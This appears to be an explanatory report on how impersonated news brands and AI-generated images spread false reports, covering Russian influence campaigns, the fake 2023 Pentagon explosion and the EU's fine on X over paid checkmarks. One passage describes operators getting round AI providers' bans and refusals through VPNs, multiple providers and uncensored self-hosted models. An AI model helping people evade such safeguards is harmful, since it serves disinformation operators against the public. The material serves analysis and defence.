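# AI-generated images and impersonated news outlets: how false reports spread and why account bans rarely stop them

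## How false reports borrow the name of a news outlet

On social media, readers recognise a news report by the account's name, its logo, the badge next to the name and the picture underneath. Most platforms check none of these before a post appears. Anyone can type a name, copy a logo or upload a picture. Twitter staff used to confirm who held an account before granting it a badge, but X (Twitter's name since July 2023) sells the same blue mark with a subscription.

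Impersonation here means presenting an account, website, clip or article as the work of a news organisation or journalist who did not make it. Some people do it for advertising income, because false news draws clicks. Others do it for politics, usually as part of an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to shift what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Three Russian campaigns dominate the political cases. The operators of Doppelganger copy newspaper websites, those of Matryoshka forge news clips, and those of Storm-1516 stage more elaborate stories, often on news sites they have made up.

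Using a real outlet's name is attractive because people already trust it. Researchers cited in The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025) think the forgers also aim to weaken that trust. On this view, even a failed forgery has some value to its maker. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), a digest of research by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, says that viewers who believe a fake accept its smear, while those who see it exposed learn that a familiar logo doesn't prove a report is real.

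### Five ways to borrow a name

The easiest method is a lookalike account, whose name and logo suggest a news organisation. In May 2023 an account called BloombergFeed, unconnected to Bloomberg News, posted a false report of an explosion near the Pentagon. Other accounts imitate no particular outlet. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a guide for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that many X accounts spreading falsehoods about the war have the blue badge and usernames containing the word "news".

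Copying an outlet's website takes more preparation. The operator reproduces the page design and puts it at a lookalike domain, a web address chosen to be mistaken for the real one (a practice also called typosquatting). Novaknown reports that Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, documented a fake Le Monde page whose address was the paper's name followed by ".com.co".

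People who forge video clips don't need a website. They put a broadcaster's logo and on-screen graphics over footage of their choice, and sometimes add a clone of a real reporter's voice. In March 2026, Matryoshka's operators put the logos of real outlets on videos that falsely reported an attempt to kill Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, according to Telex's *Russian bot network spreads fake news about assassination attempt against Orbán* (2026).

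Some false reports carry a real journalist's byline. The French journalist Audrey Parmentier found her name on a fabricated story about the suicide of a surgeon who never existed, according to Daly's article *Fake News Flooding Europe* in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media.

An invented outlet is a news brand that exists only to publish false reports. Its makers imitate the general look of a newspaper rather than a particular title, and they surround the false stories with ordinary ones. *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes a group of sites resembling French local papers, whose makers used AI to spin genuine news under alarming headlines. Researchers think the likely operator is John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who lives in Moscow. Such sites need not be political. The people behind Channel3Now,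 which published a false name for the suspect in the 2024 Southport murders in England, set it up to make money, according to Alan Turing Institute research covered in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026).

### What a picture adds

A sceptical reader may question a headline on its own, but a picture seems to provide evidence for it, even if the picture isn't very good. Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, argues that most people who could spot a fake by examining it scroll past instead and keep a quick impression. He also thinks AI-made content misleads most when it appears alongside real material.

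Full Fact's *False claims Laura Kuenssberg clashed with Rupert Lowe on air shared online* describes a crude example, a picture of a confrontation between the BBC presenter and a British politician that never took place. The studio set was wrong, and lettering in the background read "BBC BC Sunday". Several commenters called the picture a fake, but others appeared to believe it.

Before image generators, someone who wanted a picture for a false report had to find one, typically an old photograph or video-game footage, and write a new caption for it. People still do this constantly. Tuquero traced a photograph of fighters who had supposedly just captured towns in northern Israel to a 2023 Hezbollah exercise, and a video of a supposed explosion in the Iran war to a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. The forger must settle for a picture that roughly fits, and a reverse-image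 search will often find the original, which is still online.

A synthetic image is one that an AI model has made or substantially altered. A forger can describe an event and get a picture of it in moments, for almost nothing, whether or not anything like it ever happened. Because a search has no earlier copy to find, a checker has to rely on details that don't match the real place, a watermark (a signal that some generators hide in the file), or the absence of anyone else's footage. The last of these is underrated, and Tuquero points out that if Iran had really sunk an American aircraft carrier, as one fake video showed, people nearby would probably have filmed it too.

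Text and web pages, like pictures, have become cheap to produce. Novaknown quotes Chine Labbé of NewsGuard as saying that "it costs nothing to create a fake news site using AI".

### One false report, from rally to retraction

In late March 2026, three weeks before Hungary's election, a report appeared, apparently from the broadcaster Euronews, about Péter Magyar, who hoped to unseat Orbán. According to the report, Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa" at a rally and promised to withdraw from agreements with the United States. The Gnida Project, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, attributed the report to Storm-1516.

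Malashenko (2026) analyzed the clip for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*. The forgers took footage of a real rally, which Magyar's own YouTube account had published on 22 March, and replaced the sound with a female narrator reading the invented quotation. Two AI-detection tools put the chance that the audio was synthetic at 99 percent and 91.4 percent, so AI probably supplied only the voice. Nothing in Magyar's full speech matched the quotation.

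The clip had the Euronews logo. *Impersonating Euronews* (Paternoster and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that an accompanying article appeared under a real byline on a copy of the Euronews website, at an address with "us" between "euronews" and "com". The forgers therefore combined three of the five methods for one story. Malashenko found on 24 March that the domain was four days old, so it was registered around 20 March, before the rally footage was online. Whoever bought it seems to have had the fake site ready and then looked for a story to publish on it.

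Copies of the clip were circulating by the evening of 23 March. The next day an X account called SprinterPress posted the clip with a summary and a link to the fake article.

Accounts posted the clip in quick succession with similar captions, which Paternoster and Batista Cabanas took as a sign of coordination. Most were anonymous, and X's location tool placed them in the United States and Africa. These are amplifier accounts, which repost or link to a report to make it look popular. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) studied the wider campaign in *Hungary for more* and found that its amplifiers included commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa and influencers whom the operators had probably paid.

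AI helps least at this stage. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that an operator can generate any amount of content and still struggle without a credible way to put it in front of people.

A false report succeeds when real people or real media repeat it, because its origin then becomes hard to see. Researchers call this process narrative laundering. The story about Magyar doesn't seem to have got far. After the election, disinformation analysts told Euronews (2026) that the Russian campaign had reached fewer people than they had feared. Other operators approach editors directly. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) described an Iranian operation whose seven fake journalists placed articles in roughly a dozen online publications, some with substantial audiences.

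Correction was quick, and by 24 March Euronews had published a denial and the copied website had gone offline. But the operators had other stories. On 10 April, *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026) reported a forged Sky News item about Magyar withdrawing from the race. It also reported Facebook advertisements, linked to the same campaign, about a conscription plan that his party's manifesto explicitly ruled out. The page that bought the advertisements was listed as a beauty salon.

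### Who can act, and when

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes analysing online operations in phases so that investigators can detect and disrupt them sooner. Applying this approach to a false news report shows how widely scattered the tools behind it are.

| Stage | Tool | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Refusing the request, or closing the user's account | The company that runs the AI model |
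| Dressed as news | Seizing or suspending a lookalike domain | Domain sellers, arbitration panels, courts |
| Launched | Removing the post, banning the account, blocking the link | The platform |
| Amplified | Labelling the picture as AI-made, banning amplifier accounts | The platform |
| Amplified | Cutting off earnings | The platform, advertising networks |
| Picked up and corrected | Publishing a correction | The impersonated outlet, fact-checkers, users who write Community Notes on X |

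Community Notes are corrections that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree both find them helpful.

Refusing service is the earliest safeguard, and it is easy to get around. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but according to Antoniuk, the Russian operators whose accounts it closed in October 2026 had connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Operators also spread their work over several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other firms' video generators. Some operators avoid AI companies' services by running a model themselves. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) found that the people running CopyCop, the network of sites tied to Storm-1516, were probably writing articles with uncensored versions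 of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download and run.

Action against a domain is slower than blocking links to it, but more final. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) records that in October 2023 the French government won control of an address that imitated its foreign ministry's, after a ruling from the World Intellectual Property Organization. A platform can block a link on its own, but Doppelganger's operators responded by sending readers through chains of intermediate addresses that the platform had not yet blocked.

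Labels on AI-generated posts depend heavily on the cooperation of the people posting them. When a paying X user posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, asked the user to label it. The user ignored him and the video stayed up, Daily Sabah reported. Threatening such users' income may work better. In a sample that Indicator examined, every account with a Community Note for misleading war footage had a blue tick and so could earn from its posts. However, that threat means little to an operator on a government's payroll.

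### How platforms find accounts, and what a ban reaches

Platforms find some of the accounts they ban through user reports, which moderators or software check against the rules. Reports work only when somebody recognises the fake, and fakes are made to avoid that. Automated systems look for patterns that no single reader could see, such as accounts that opened together, share an internet connection or post near-identical text within minutes.

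Despite having so much data of their own, social media companies also rely on outside tips to find accounts that spread false reports. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 11 Facebook accounts posting bogus stories about politicians, mostly with AI images. Several stayed active until BBC Wales contacted Meta, Facebook's owner, and Meta removed the last six only after Full Fact also got in touch. AI companies share leads too. When OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation called Storm-2035 and shared its findings, Meta confirmed that a related Instagram account was part of an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

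A ban permanently suspends an account on a platform, and the owner loses the followers and history attached to it. This hurts someone who has spent years building an audience much more than an operator who treats accounts as disposable and loses only the price of a replacement. The operator still has its staff, scripts, forged clips and budget.

Operators plan for account bans. Doppelganger's operators bought Facebook advertisements through "burner" accounts, which they used once and abandoned. Matryoshka's operators often post from accounts hijacked from real people and drop each one after a video or two, according to researchers at the monitoring project Antibot4Navalny in an article republished by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers. A ban on such an account comes after the operator has finished with it and punishes the rightful owner, if anyone.

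Operations can also survive bans by AI companies. OpenAI (2025) reported that Storm-2035 had returned a year after the first bans, though its new posts drew practically no response from real people. After OpenAI acted against an operation built around a supposed research institute that praised Russia, the institute's website stayed live and kept publishing, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank.

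Some measures target the operator. In July 2023, the European Union sanctioned the two Russian companies behind Doppelganger, Struktura and the Social Design Agency, freezing any assets they held in the EU. The United States sanctioned them in March 2024. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the agency's network as operating continuously from 2022 through 2026.

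## The false Pentagon explosion of May 2023

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large pale building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. There was no explosion, but US share prices dipped for a few minutes before recovering. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called the incident possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. Journalists later timed many of the posts to the minute, so we can compare the picture's spread with share prices and Twitter's response.

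### From a Facebook page to Indian television

The picture first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted about QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular on the American far right. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that nobody knew who had made it or why.

The earliest tweet the news agency AFP could find came from an account that promoted QAnon, according to The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The Washington Post reporter Joseph Menn, working with the tracking firm Alethea, later named the earliest confirmed poster as @CBKNEWS121, which had tweeted "I stand with Putin" earlier that month. *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (Saliba, 2023) describes a post made at 8:42 a.m. by a checkmarked account that called itself a news organisation. These are probably all the same account, though Saliba could not confirm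 that the 8:42 post was the first.

Large accounts didn't pick up the story for more than an hour. One of the first was OSINTdefender, whose owner told The Washington Post that the report had come from the chat service Discord (*A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, 2023). It was posted there by the person who runs Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account that publishes market headlines and has no tie to Bloomberg News. The times below are Eastern, and the price movements come from *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion* (O'Sullivan and Passantino, CNN).

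| Time | Posts and denials | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 8:42 | An account with a checkmark tweets the picture | Market closed until 9:30 |
| 10:04 | OSINTdefender tweets it to 336,000 followers | |
| 10:06 | Walter Bloomberg tweets the report, which gets at least 730,000 views | S&P 500 up 0.02% on the day; Dow Jones index starts to fall |
| 10:09 | | S&P 500 down 0.15% |
| 10:10 | Arlington's fire department gets its first call about the report | Dow about 80 points lower |
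| 10:11 | | S&P 500 positive again |
| 10:13 | | Dow fully recovered |
| 10:27 | The fire department denies the report | |

BloombergFeed, which had a paid checkmark, posted the picture with the words "Large Explosion near The Pentagon Complex in Washington, D.C. - Initial Report". The wording resembled a newswire report, except for the location, because the Pentagon is in Arlington, Virginia. The Washington Post gave the time of the post only as "Monday morning", so it is unclear whether it came before or after prices fell. The financial site ZeroHedge and a cryptocurrency account called WhaleChart also spread the picture, and WhaleChart's tweet got more than 500,000 views, according to Hurst's *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter*. The analysis firm Cyabra counted about 3,785 accounts that mentioned the story, dozens of them with checkmarks, and told Saliba that it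 saw no sign of coordination.

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, tweeted "reports of an explosion" to more than three million followers. It deleted the tweet within minutes, according to Snopes, or after some hours, according to Gizmodo. By then the Indian channel Republic TV had broadcast the story and the picture, citing RT. Neither broadcaster seems to have checked with anyone in Arlington first. The Quint's *Media Outlets Share AI-Generated Image as a Real Explosion Near USA's Pentagon* lists four more Indian outlets that ran the claim, most of them with the picture. Republic retracted its report and explained that RT had deleted the post.

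Captain Nate Hiner, who handles emergency communications for Arlington's fire department, made the checks that they had skipped. His department's software had sent no alert, the list of active emergency calls contained nothing near the Pentagon, and he found the picture on social media but no eyewitnesses. He told The Washington Post that it took him about five minutes to realise the report was false. He then contacted the Defense Department and the Pentagon's own police force, and posted the denial 17 minutes after that first call. The Pentagon police retweeted a denial from an account with no badge, and by 4 p.m. it had 78,000 views, roughly a tenth of Walter Bloomberg's total.

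### Why the picture looked false

Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available material, said in a tweet reproduced by NPR (2023) that he was confident AI had made the picture. He pointed to the front of the building and to a fence that merged into the crowd barriers. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed more flaws in MarketBeat's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023), a republished Associated Press fact-check. Grass and concrete faded into each other, the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon, and a black pole rose from the pavement while also forming part of the fence. Farid told CNN that such structural mistakes would not appear if someone had only added smoke to an existing photo. His argument is the main reason to think that an AI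 model made the whole scene, since nobody has traced the file to a particular tool.

Waters also noticed that nobody else had posted a picture, a video or a first-hand account, although a real bomb in Washington would produce "scores and scores of pictures", as 9NEWS quoted him. Unlike the strange fence, which is evidence about how someone made the picture, the missing witnesses are evidence about whether anything happened. Newer image generators make fewer mistakes with fences, but they can't produce independent eyewitness reports from many accounts with a history within a few minutes.

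### How far prices fell

Published figures for the fall differ, but most of them can be reconciled. By O'Sullivan and Passantino's readings, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 0.17 percentage points between 10:06 and 10:09. AFP measured the low at 0.29 percent below Friday's close, which the Associated Press and Bloomberg rounded to 0.3 percent. The market probably kept falling briefly after 10:09, since the Dow reached its low at about 10:10.

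Snopes, citing Insider, reported a fall of 0.26 percent four minutes after a prominent user's tweet. The Washington Post reported that the Dow lost 85 points within four minutes. The Dow was then at roughly 33,400, so 85 points is about 0.25 percent, and the two figures may well describe the same movement.

The outlier is half a trillion dollars. The Kobeissi Letter, an investment newsletter, posted that the S&P 500 had fallen 30 points, a "$500 billion market cap swing", as PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) recorded. To test this we need the total value of the companies in the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q2 2023 Buybacks Decline 18.8%* (2023) gives $34.3 trillion for the end of March and $37.2 trillion for the end of June. SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2023), from the trade association for American securities firms,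 uses $36.4 trillion. At $36 trillion:

- 0.17 percent is about $61 billion.
- 0.26 percent is about $94 billion.
- 0.3 percent is about $108 billion.
- $500 billion would need a fall of about 1.4 percent, more than four times the largest fall that the news agencies measured.

The evidence doesn't support the claim of a 30-point fall either. The broker XTB reported in *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets* (2023) that its own price for the index dropped 30 points to 4,180. That low matches AFP's figure, because the S&P 500 had closed at about 4,192 on Friday. But a 30-point fall would have started from 4,210, and CNN reported that the index was almost level with Friday's close at 10:06. The fall was therefore nearer 13 points. Even a 30-point fall would have been worth only about $255 billion. Reaching $500 billion requires counting the fall and the rebound together,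 which is perhaps what "swing" meant.

Others repeated the $500 billion figure without the qualifier. DW's *AI* (2023) equated a fall of 0.3 percent with around $500 billion, which would make the S&P 500 worth more than $160 trillion. Nearly three years later, *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) still cited an article headlined "S&P Sheds $500 Billion from Fake Pentagon Explosion". The better estimate is a brief drop of about $100 billion in market value. Only people who sold in those few minutes lost money, and whoever bought from them gained.

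### Whether the posts caused the fall

Stock prices turned down at 10:06, the same minute Walter Bloomberg tweeted and two minutes after OSINTdefender did, which is consistent with the tweets causing the drop. The Associated Press found that gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose, as they tend to when investors look for safety.

SIFMA's figures put the VIX, a measure of the volatility that option prices imply, at an average of 17.64 for that month. This is an annual percentage, and dividing it by the square root of 252 trading days gives a typical daily move of about 1.1 percent. The same scaling gives a typical move of about 0.11 percent for four minutes of a 390-minute session. The fall of 0.26 to 0.3 percent was two to three times that, but four-minute falls of this size are not rare over a whole day of trading, particularly in the first hour. Investors were also nervous that the US government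 might default on its debt. The size of the fall is therefore weak evidence that the posts caused it, but its timing, its complete reversal and the rise in gold and bonds together make it likely that they did.

The picture had been on Twitter for more than half an hour of open trading before prices moved, and it had no visible effect until accounts that traders follow passed it on. Prices recovered 14 minutes before the official denial, so the denial did not cause the recovery. Some traders may have read the early doubts about the picture, and others may have noticed that no news agency was reporting an attack.

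Adam Kobeissi, who edits The Kobeissi Letter, blamed software that reads headlines and trades on them within milliseconds. Pat O'Hare of the analysis firm Briefing.com also thought machines had picked up the story, but said the decline was small for such bad news. Nir Vulkan, an economist at Oxford, told DW he doubted such programs would be the main cause of volatility after fake images. He said these programs have little capital compared with hedge funds, whose algorithms hold positions for much longer and would not react sharply to a short-term move. This would explain why the fall was so small, even if fast programs started it.

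### What the picture and the false name each added

Two other false reports moved American markets without any synthetic image.

| | April 2013 | May 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Explosions at the White House, president injured | Explosion near the Pentagon | Trump considering a 90-day pause in tariffs |
| Main carriers | The Associated Press's real account, hacked | Walter Bloomberg, BloombergFeed, RT and others | Walter Bloomberg, CNBC, Reuters |
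| Picture | None | Synthetic | None |
| Move in the S&P 500 | Down about 0.9% | Down about 0.3% | Up more than 7%, then nearly all of it lost |
| Duration | About 5 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes | Under half an hour |

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and sent a false report to nearly two million followers at 1:07 p.m. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reported that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes. The Associated Press (2013) reported that prices had fully recovered by about 1:13. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) models how opinions spread among traders and uses this crash as its example. It argues that the tweet alone cannot explain the crash, which also depended on the rapid retweeting and, probably, automated trading that followed.

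The 2013 fall was about three times as deep in percentage terms as the one in 2023, even though no picture was involved. The hackers controlled an account that newsrooms and trading desks already followed, while BloombergFeed's owner could only imitate one. The comparison is imperfect, because an injured president is graver news than smoke near an office building. Still, it's hard to argue from these two cases that the picture caused most of the 2023 fall.

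The tariff rumour of 7 April 2025 was far larger. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs that had sent shares tumbling, and he replied that the president would decide. Czopek (2025) traces what happened next in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. Prices began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, with nearly 700 followers and a paid checkmark, posted that Trump was considering the pause, and Walter Bloomberg repeated this to 850,000 followers two minutes later. CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's. The White House denied this at 10:33 and 10:38. Dow Jones Market Data measured a $2.4 trillion swing between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings*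 (2025). The 7 percent in the table comes from Roberts (2025), *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*. On 9 April Trump announced a pause for every country except China.

Prices rose before the first known post on X, so the posts cannot have started the rally, and the headline's origin is still unclear. Hammer Capital's owner wrote that trading desks had been circulating it since 10:09. Walter Bloomberg's owner told The Wall Street Journal that the movement in prices, which the rumour itself had caused, had helped persuade them that the headline was real. The swing was so large mainly because investors were desperate to hear this news and it was plausible enough to come almost true.

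By 2025 many readers had come to treat Walter Bloomberg, which also borrowed the Bloomberg name, as a reliable source of business news. BloombergFeed had only its name, its checkmark and the wording of its post to make it look credible. Whether BloombergFeed contributed to the 2023 dip is unproven, because OSINTdefender and Walter Bloomberg had already reached large audiences when prices turned, and Republic TV cited RT rather than BloombergFeed.

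The picture probably mattered more to broadcasters than to traders, because it gave television channels something to show. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told The Washington Post that people readily share things that "don't look exactly right but feel right". The picture also made the report easier to check. Hiner could see at a glance that the building was not the Pentagon, whereas a line of text from the Associated Press's own account offered no such clue. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory said that anyone experienced with Photoshop could have made the image, and probably made it better.

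### What the suspension achieved

Twitter suspended BloombergFeed the same morning, though no reports give the exact time. Even if Twitter had acted at 10:07, the tweets from Walter Bloomberg, OSINTdefender, WhaleChart and RT would have stayed up. In 2013 Twitter took only 15 minutes to suspend the hacked Associated Press account, after about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). By then stock prices had been back to normal for about nine minutes.

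The suspension stopped one anonymous owner from using an established account to pass as Bloomberg again, but it did not affect the other people who had spread the story, most of whom had not impersonated anyone and may have believed it. Several deleted their posts or issued corrections, which did more than the suspension to clear the false report from Twitter. The Walter Bloomberg account stayed online, and in April 2025 its owner again passed on a false headline and deleted it.

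A suspension also can't stop anyone from profiting from the dip itself. Vulkan told DW that profiting from such a short movement would be very hard unless you knew it was coming or had caused it, which is already illegal. There is no evidence that anyone did so in 2023, but a person who had would have finished trading by 10:13, and losing a Twitter account would have mattered little to them.

The suspension also did not remove the copies. Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, found a Facebook video posted on 23 May in which a narrator exclaimed that America was under attack. The video showed an image of one of the previous day's tweets, which pictured smoke and a building that is not the Pentagon.

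## Paid checkmarks and the European fine on X

BloombergFeed's owner paid about eight dollars a month for the badge beside the account's name. In December 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, fined X €120 million for selling badges that still looked like proof of identity and for two other breaches. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online platforms must treat their users.

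### From confirmed identity to subscription

Twitter introduced the badge in June 2009 because impostors were posing as celebrities. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which sets out the case for the fine, Twitter gave the badge to people and organisations that applied, after confirming who they were, that the account was theirs and that they were notable. Twitter did not check whether their tweets were true.

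Twitter never managed to offer verification to everyone. It paused the programme in November 2017 because the badge was causing confusion. In May 2021 it tried to open applications to ordinary users, but stopped after it received many applications and mistakenly approved some fake accounts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 28 October 2022 and within days attacked its "lords & peasants system" of badges. From 9 November anyone could buy a badge for $7.99 a month, with very little checking. Accounts with new badges immediately posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James, the games company Valve and the drug maker Eli Lilly. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise. Twitter withdrew the offer on 11 November.

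A former Twitter employee told the Commission that several teams had helped write a risk assessment before the paid badge launched. It warned that users would confuse the new badge with the old one and that impostors would exploit this, particularly around elections. Management received the assessment and launched the badge anyway.

The subscription returned on 12 December 2022 with stricter conditions. An account had to be at least 90 days old, with a confirmed phone number and no recent changes to its profile. In April 2023 Twitter began removing badges from people who had earned them under the old rules and would not pay.

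Companies can now buy a gold badge, and governments get a grey one. A company with a gold badge can add its logo to the accounts of its staff and subsidiaries. The company chooses these affiliates, so their badges are only as reliable as X's check on the company. The Commission's case concerned the blue badge, which most impostors use.

### What X checks before granting a blue badge

X told the European Commission that software compares an applicant's name and picture with those of accounts that already have a badge, and that a reviewer then looks for signs of impersonation. The account must also have been active recently and have a confirmed phone number. Using X's figures for staff and applications, which are blacked out in the published decision, the Commission calculated that reviewers could spend at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application if they worked 40 to 60 hours a week and did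 nothing else.

Twitter used to require a checkmarked account to be "authentic", meaning it represented whoever it named, so "Anonymous Joe" could not qualify. X instead requires the account to be "non-deceptive", which an anonymous or fictitious account can be. The Commission gave the example of a checkmarked account in the name of Donald Duck.

Since September 2023 X has also been introducing optional identity checks, in which subscribers show a government document to an outside firm, Au10tix. Clicking the badge of an account that has passed the check shows that it "has been ID verified", while clicking any other blue badge shows only that the account "is verified". The badges look identical, so a reader scrolling through posts can't tell which accounts have passed the check.

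### The legal test for deceptive design

Article 25(1) of the DSA forbids platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA does not require platforms to verify users, as UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, notes, but X breached Article 25(1) by calling accounts verified when it had not reliably verified them.

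The Commission's first evidence of deception was the checkmark's design, which X had barely changed since 2009. X did explain the new meaning, but users had to open an account's page, click on the checkmark and follow a link to find the explanation. Other large platforms used similar marks for accounts they had vetted more thoroughly. X also moved subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that payment was the reason. In July 2023, France's campaign finance authority had barred candidates from using this boost in the six months before an election because it considered the boost undisclosed advertising.

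X replied that looking at a badge is not a decision, because the user doesn't have to do anything. The Commission took the view that people also make a decision when they judge whether an account is authentic, especially on a service that promotes itself as a source of news. X argued that this would put "virtually every online interface" at legal risk, and the Commission answered that minor design features would not count. Treating such a judgment as a decision is probably the most contestable step in the ruling, since the same reasoning could apply to many labels and symbols on other sites.

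### Did users already know?

X's main factual defence was that the average user understood the new badge from press coverage, X's own announcements and its help pages. The European Commission answered that the press coverage was mostly in English and had largely ended by early 2024, so newer users would have missed it.

X had a better argument in the banner that it showed to users across the European Economic Area, in all the area's languages, between May and September 2025. X counted more than 90 million unique impressions, and it had reported about 95 million monthly users in the EU that April, so the explanation was probably shown to most European users at least once. The Commission dismissed the banner because each user saw it only once and it had since disappeared, while the misleading badge remained. That is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the banner had worked, and X admitted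 that it had never researched how users understood the badge.

The only survey in the case was by Xiao, Wang, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023). More than half of their respondents wrongly believed that Twitter still required proof of identity for a blue badge. Older people and those with weaker digital skills were modestly more likely to make this mistake. X objected that three students and their supervisor had written the paper, that the sample was small and American, and that the survey took place soon after the rules changed. The complaint about the students is weak, since the paper later passed peer review at a leading security conference. The other objections have some force, because American answers from early 2023 don't tell us much about what Europeans believed in 2025. As a fallback, the Commission argued that it didn't need a survey. Under EU consumer law, authorities may judge for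 themselves how an average person would react.

Stronger evidence came from X's own 2023 risk assessment, which the DSA requires of very large platforms. In it, X said the badge was meant to show that a real human operates the account. X added that some users might wrongly think it had confirmed the holder's identity, and might give such accounts "undue influence over their civic beliefs". X complained that punishing it for this admission would encourage platforms to write less candid assessments. That is a reasonable concern, but regulators would have little reason to require the assessments if they had to ignore them.

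*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya et al., 2019) tested whether the old badge made people more likely to believe an account's posts, which is a separate question from whether they believed the account was genuine. In two online experiments, the badge made no significant difference to people's willingness to share or act on tweets from accounts they didn't know. X called the study evidence in its favour, and the Commission called it irrelevant because the case was about identity. The result also gives little reassurance about impersonated news outlets, because readers already know their names. A reader who takes an account for Bloomberg's will believe the report because of Bloomberg's reputation, so the badge only has to convince them that the account is Bloomberg's.

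### The fine and the appeal

The European Commission fined X €120 million: €45 million for the paid checkmark, €35 million for an advertising archive that was hard to search, and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It held Musk personally liable alongside his companies. The Commission rated the checkmark breach "particularly serious" but counted it in X's favour that the law was new.

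The decision lets X go on selling badges. It gave X 90 working days to end the breach and set out what it expected:

- X should stop describing accounts as verified unless it has reliably verified them.
- X should explain the badge more prominently.
- X should stop boosting badge holders in a misleading way.
- X should publicise these changes.

X could comply by checking people properly or by dropping the word "verified".

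Musk responded by calling for the EU's abolition, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X had banned the EU's advertising account, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In January 2026 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's confidential decision and called the fine a pretext for censorship. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reported that they singled out the Donald Duck account. That was a fair target, and the Commission had itself conceded that readers might see through the account, but it was more concerned about foreign governments' agents posing as ordinary citizens.

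Three appeals against the €120m fine reached the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. One came from Musk, one from X.AI Holdings and one from the two companies that run X (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). X's grounds include an inadequate investigation, a misreading of the DSA and bias, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

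On 12 March the Commission confirmed that X had proposed changes to the badge, but gave no details, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). If X had offered nothing, it would have risked further penalties that grow by the day.

In July, EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had accepted X's plan on advertising transparency and researchers' access. The plan does not cover the badge, which the December decision handled through a separate procedure. Two weeks later, in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) still warned that scammers could exploit confusion about the badge, but they thought the way X's algorithm treats accounts with the badge was a greater danger.

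On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side, arguing that the Commission had overreached. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). The court had not yet ruled. A separate DSA investigation into how X manages the risks its subscriptions pose to elections and public debate was still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

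### Does a fee keep impostors out?

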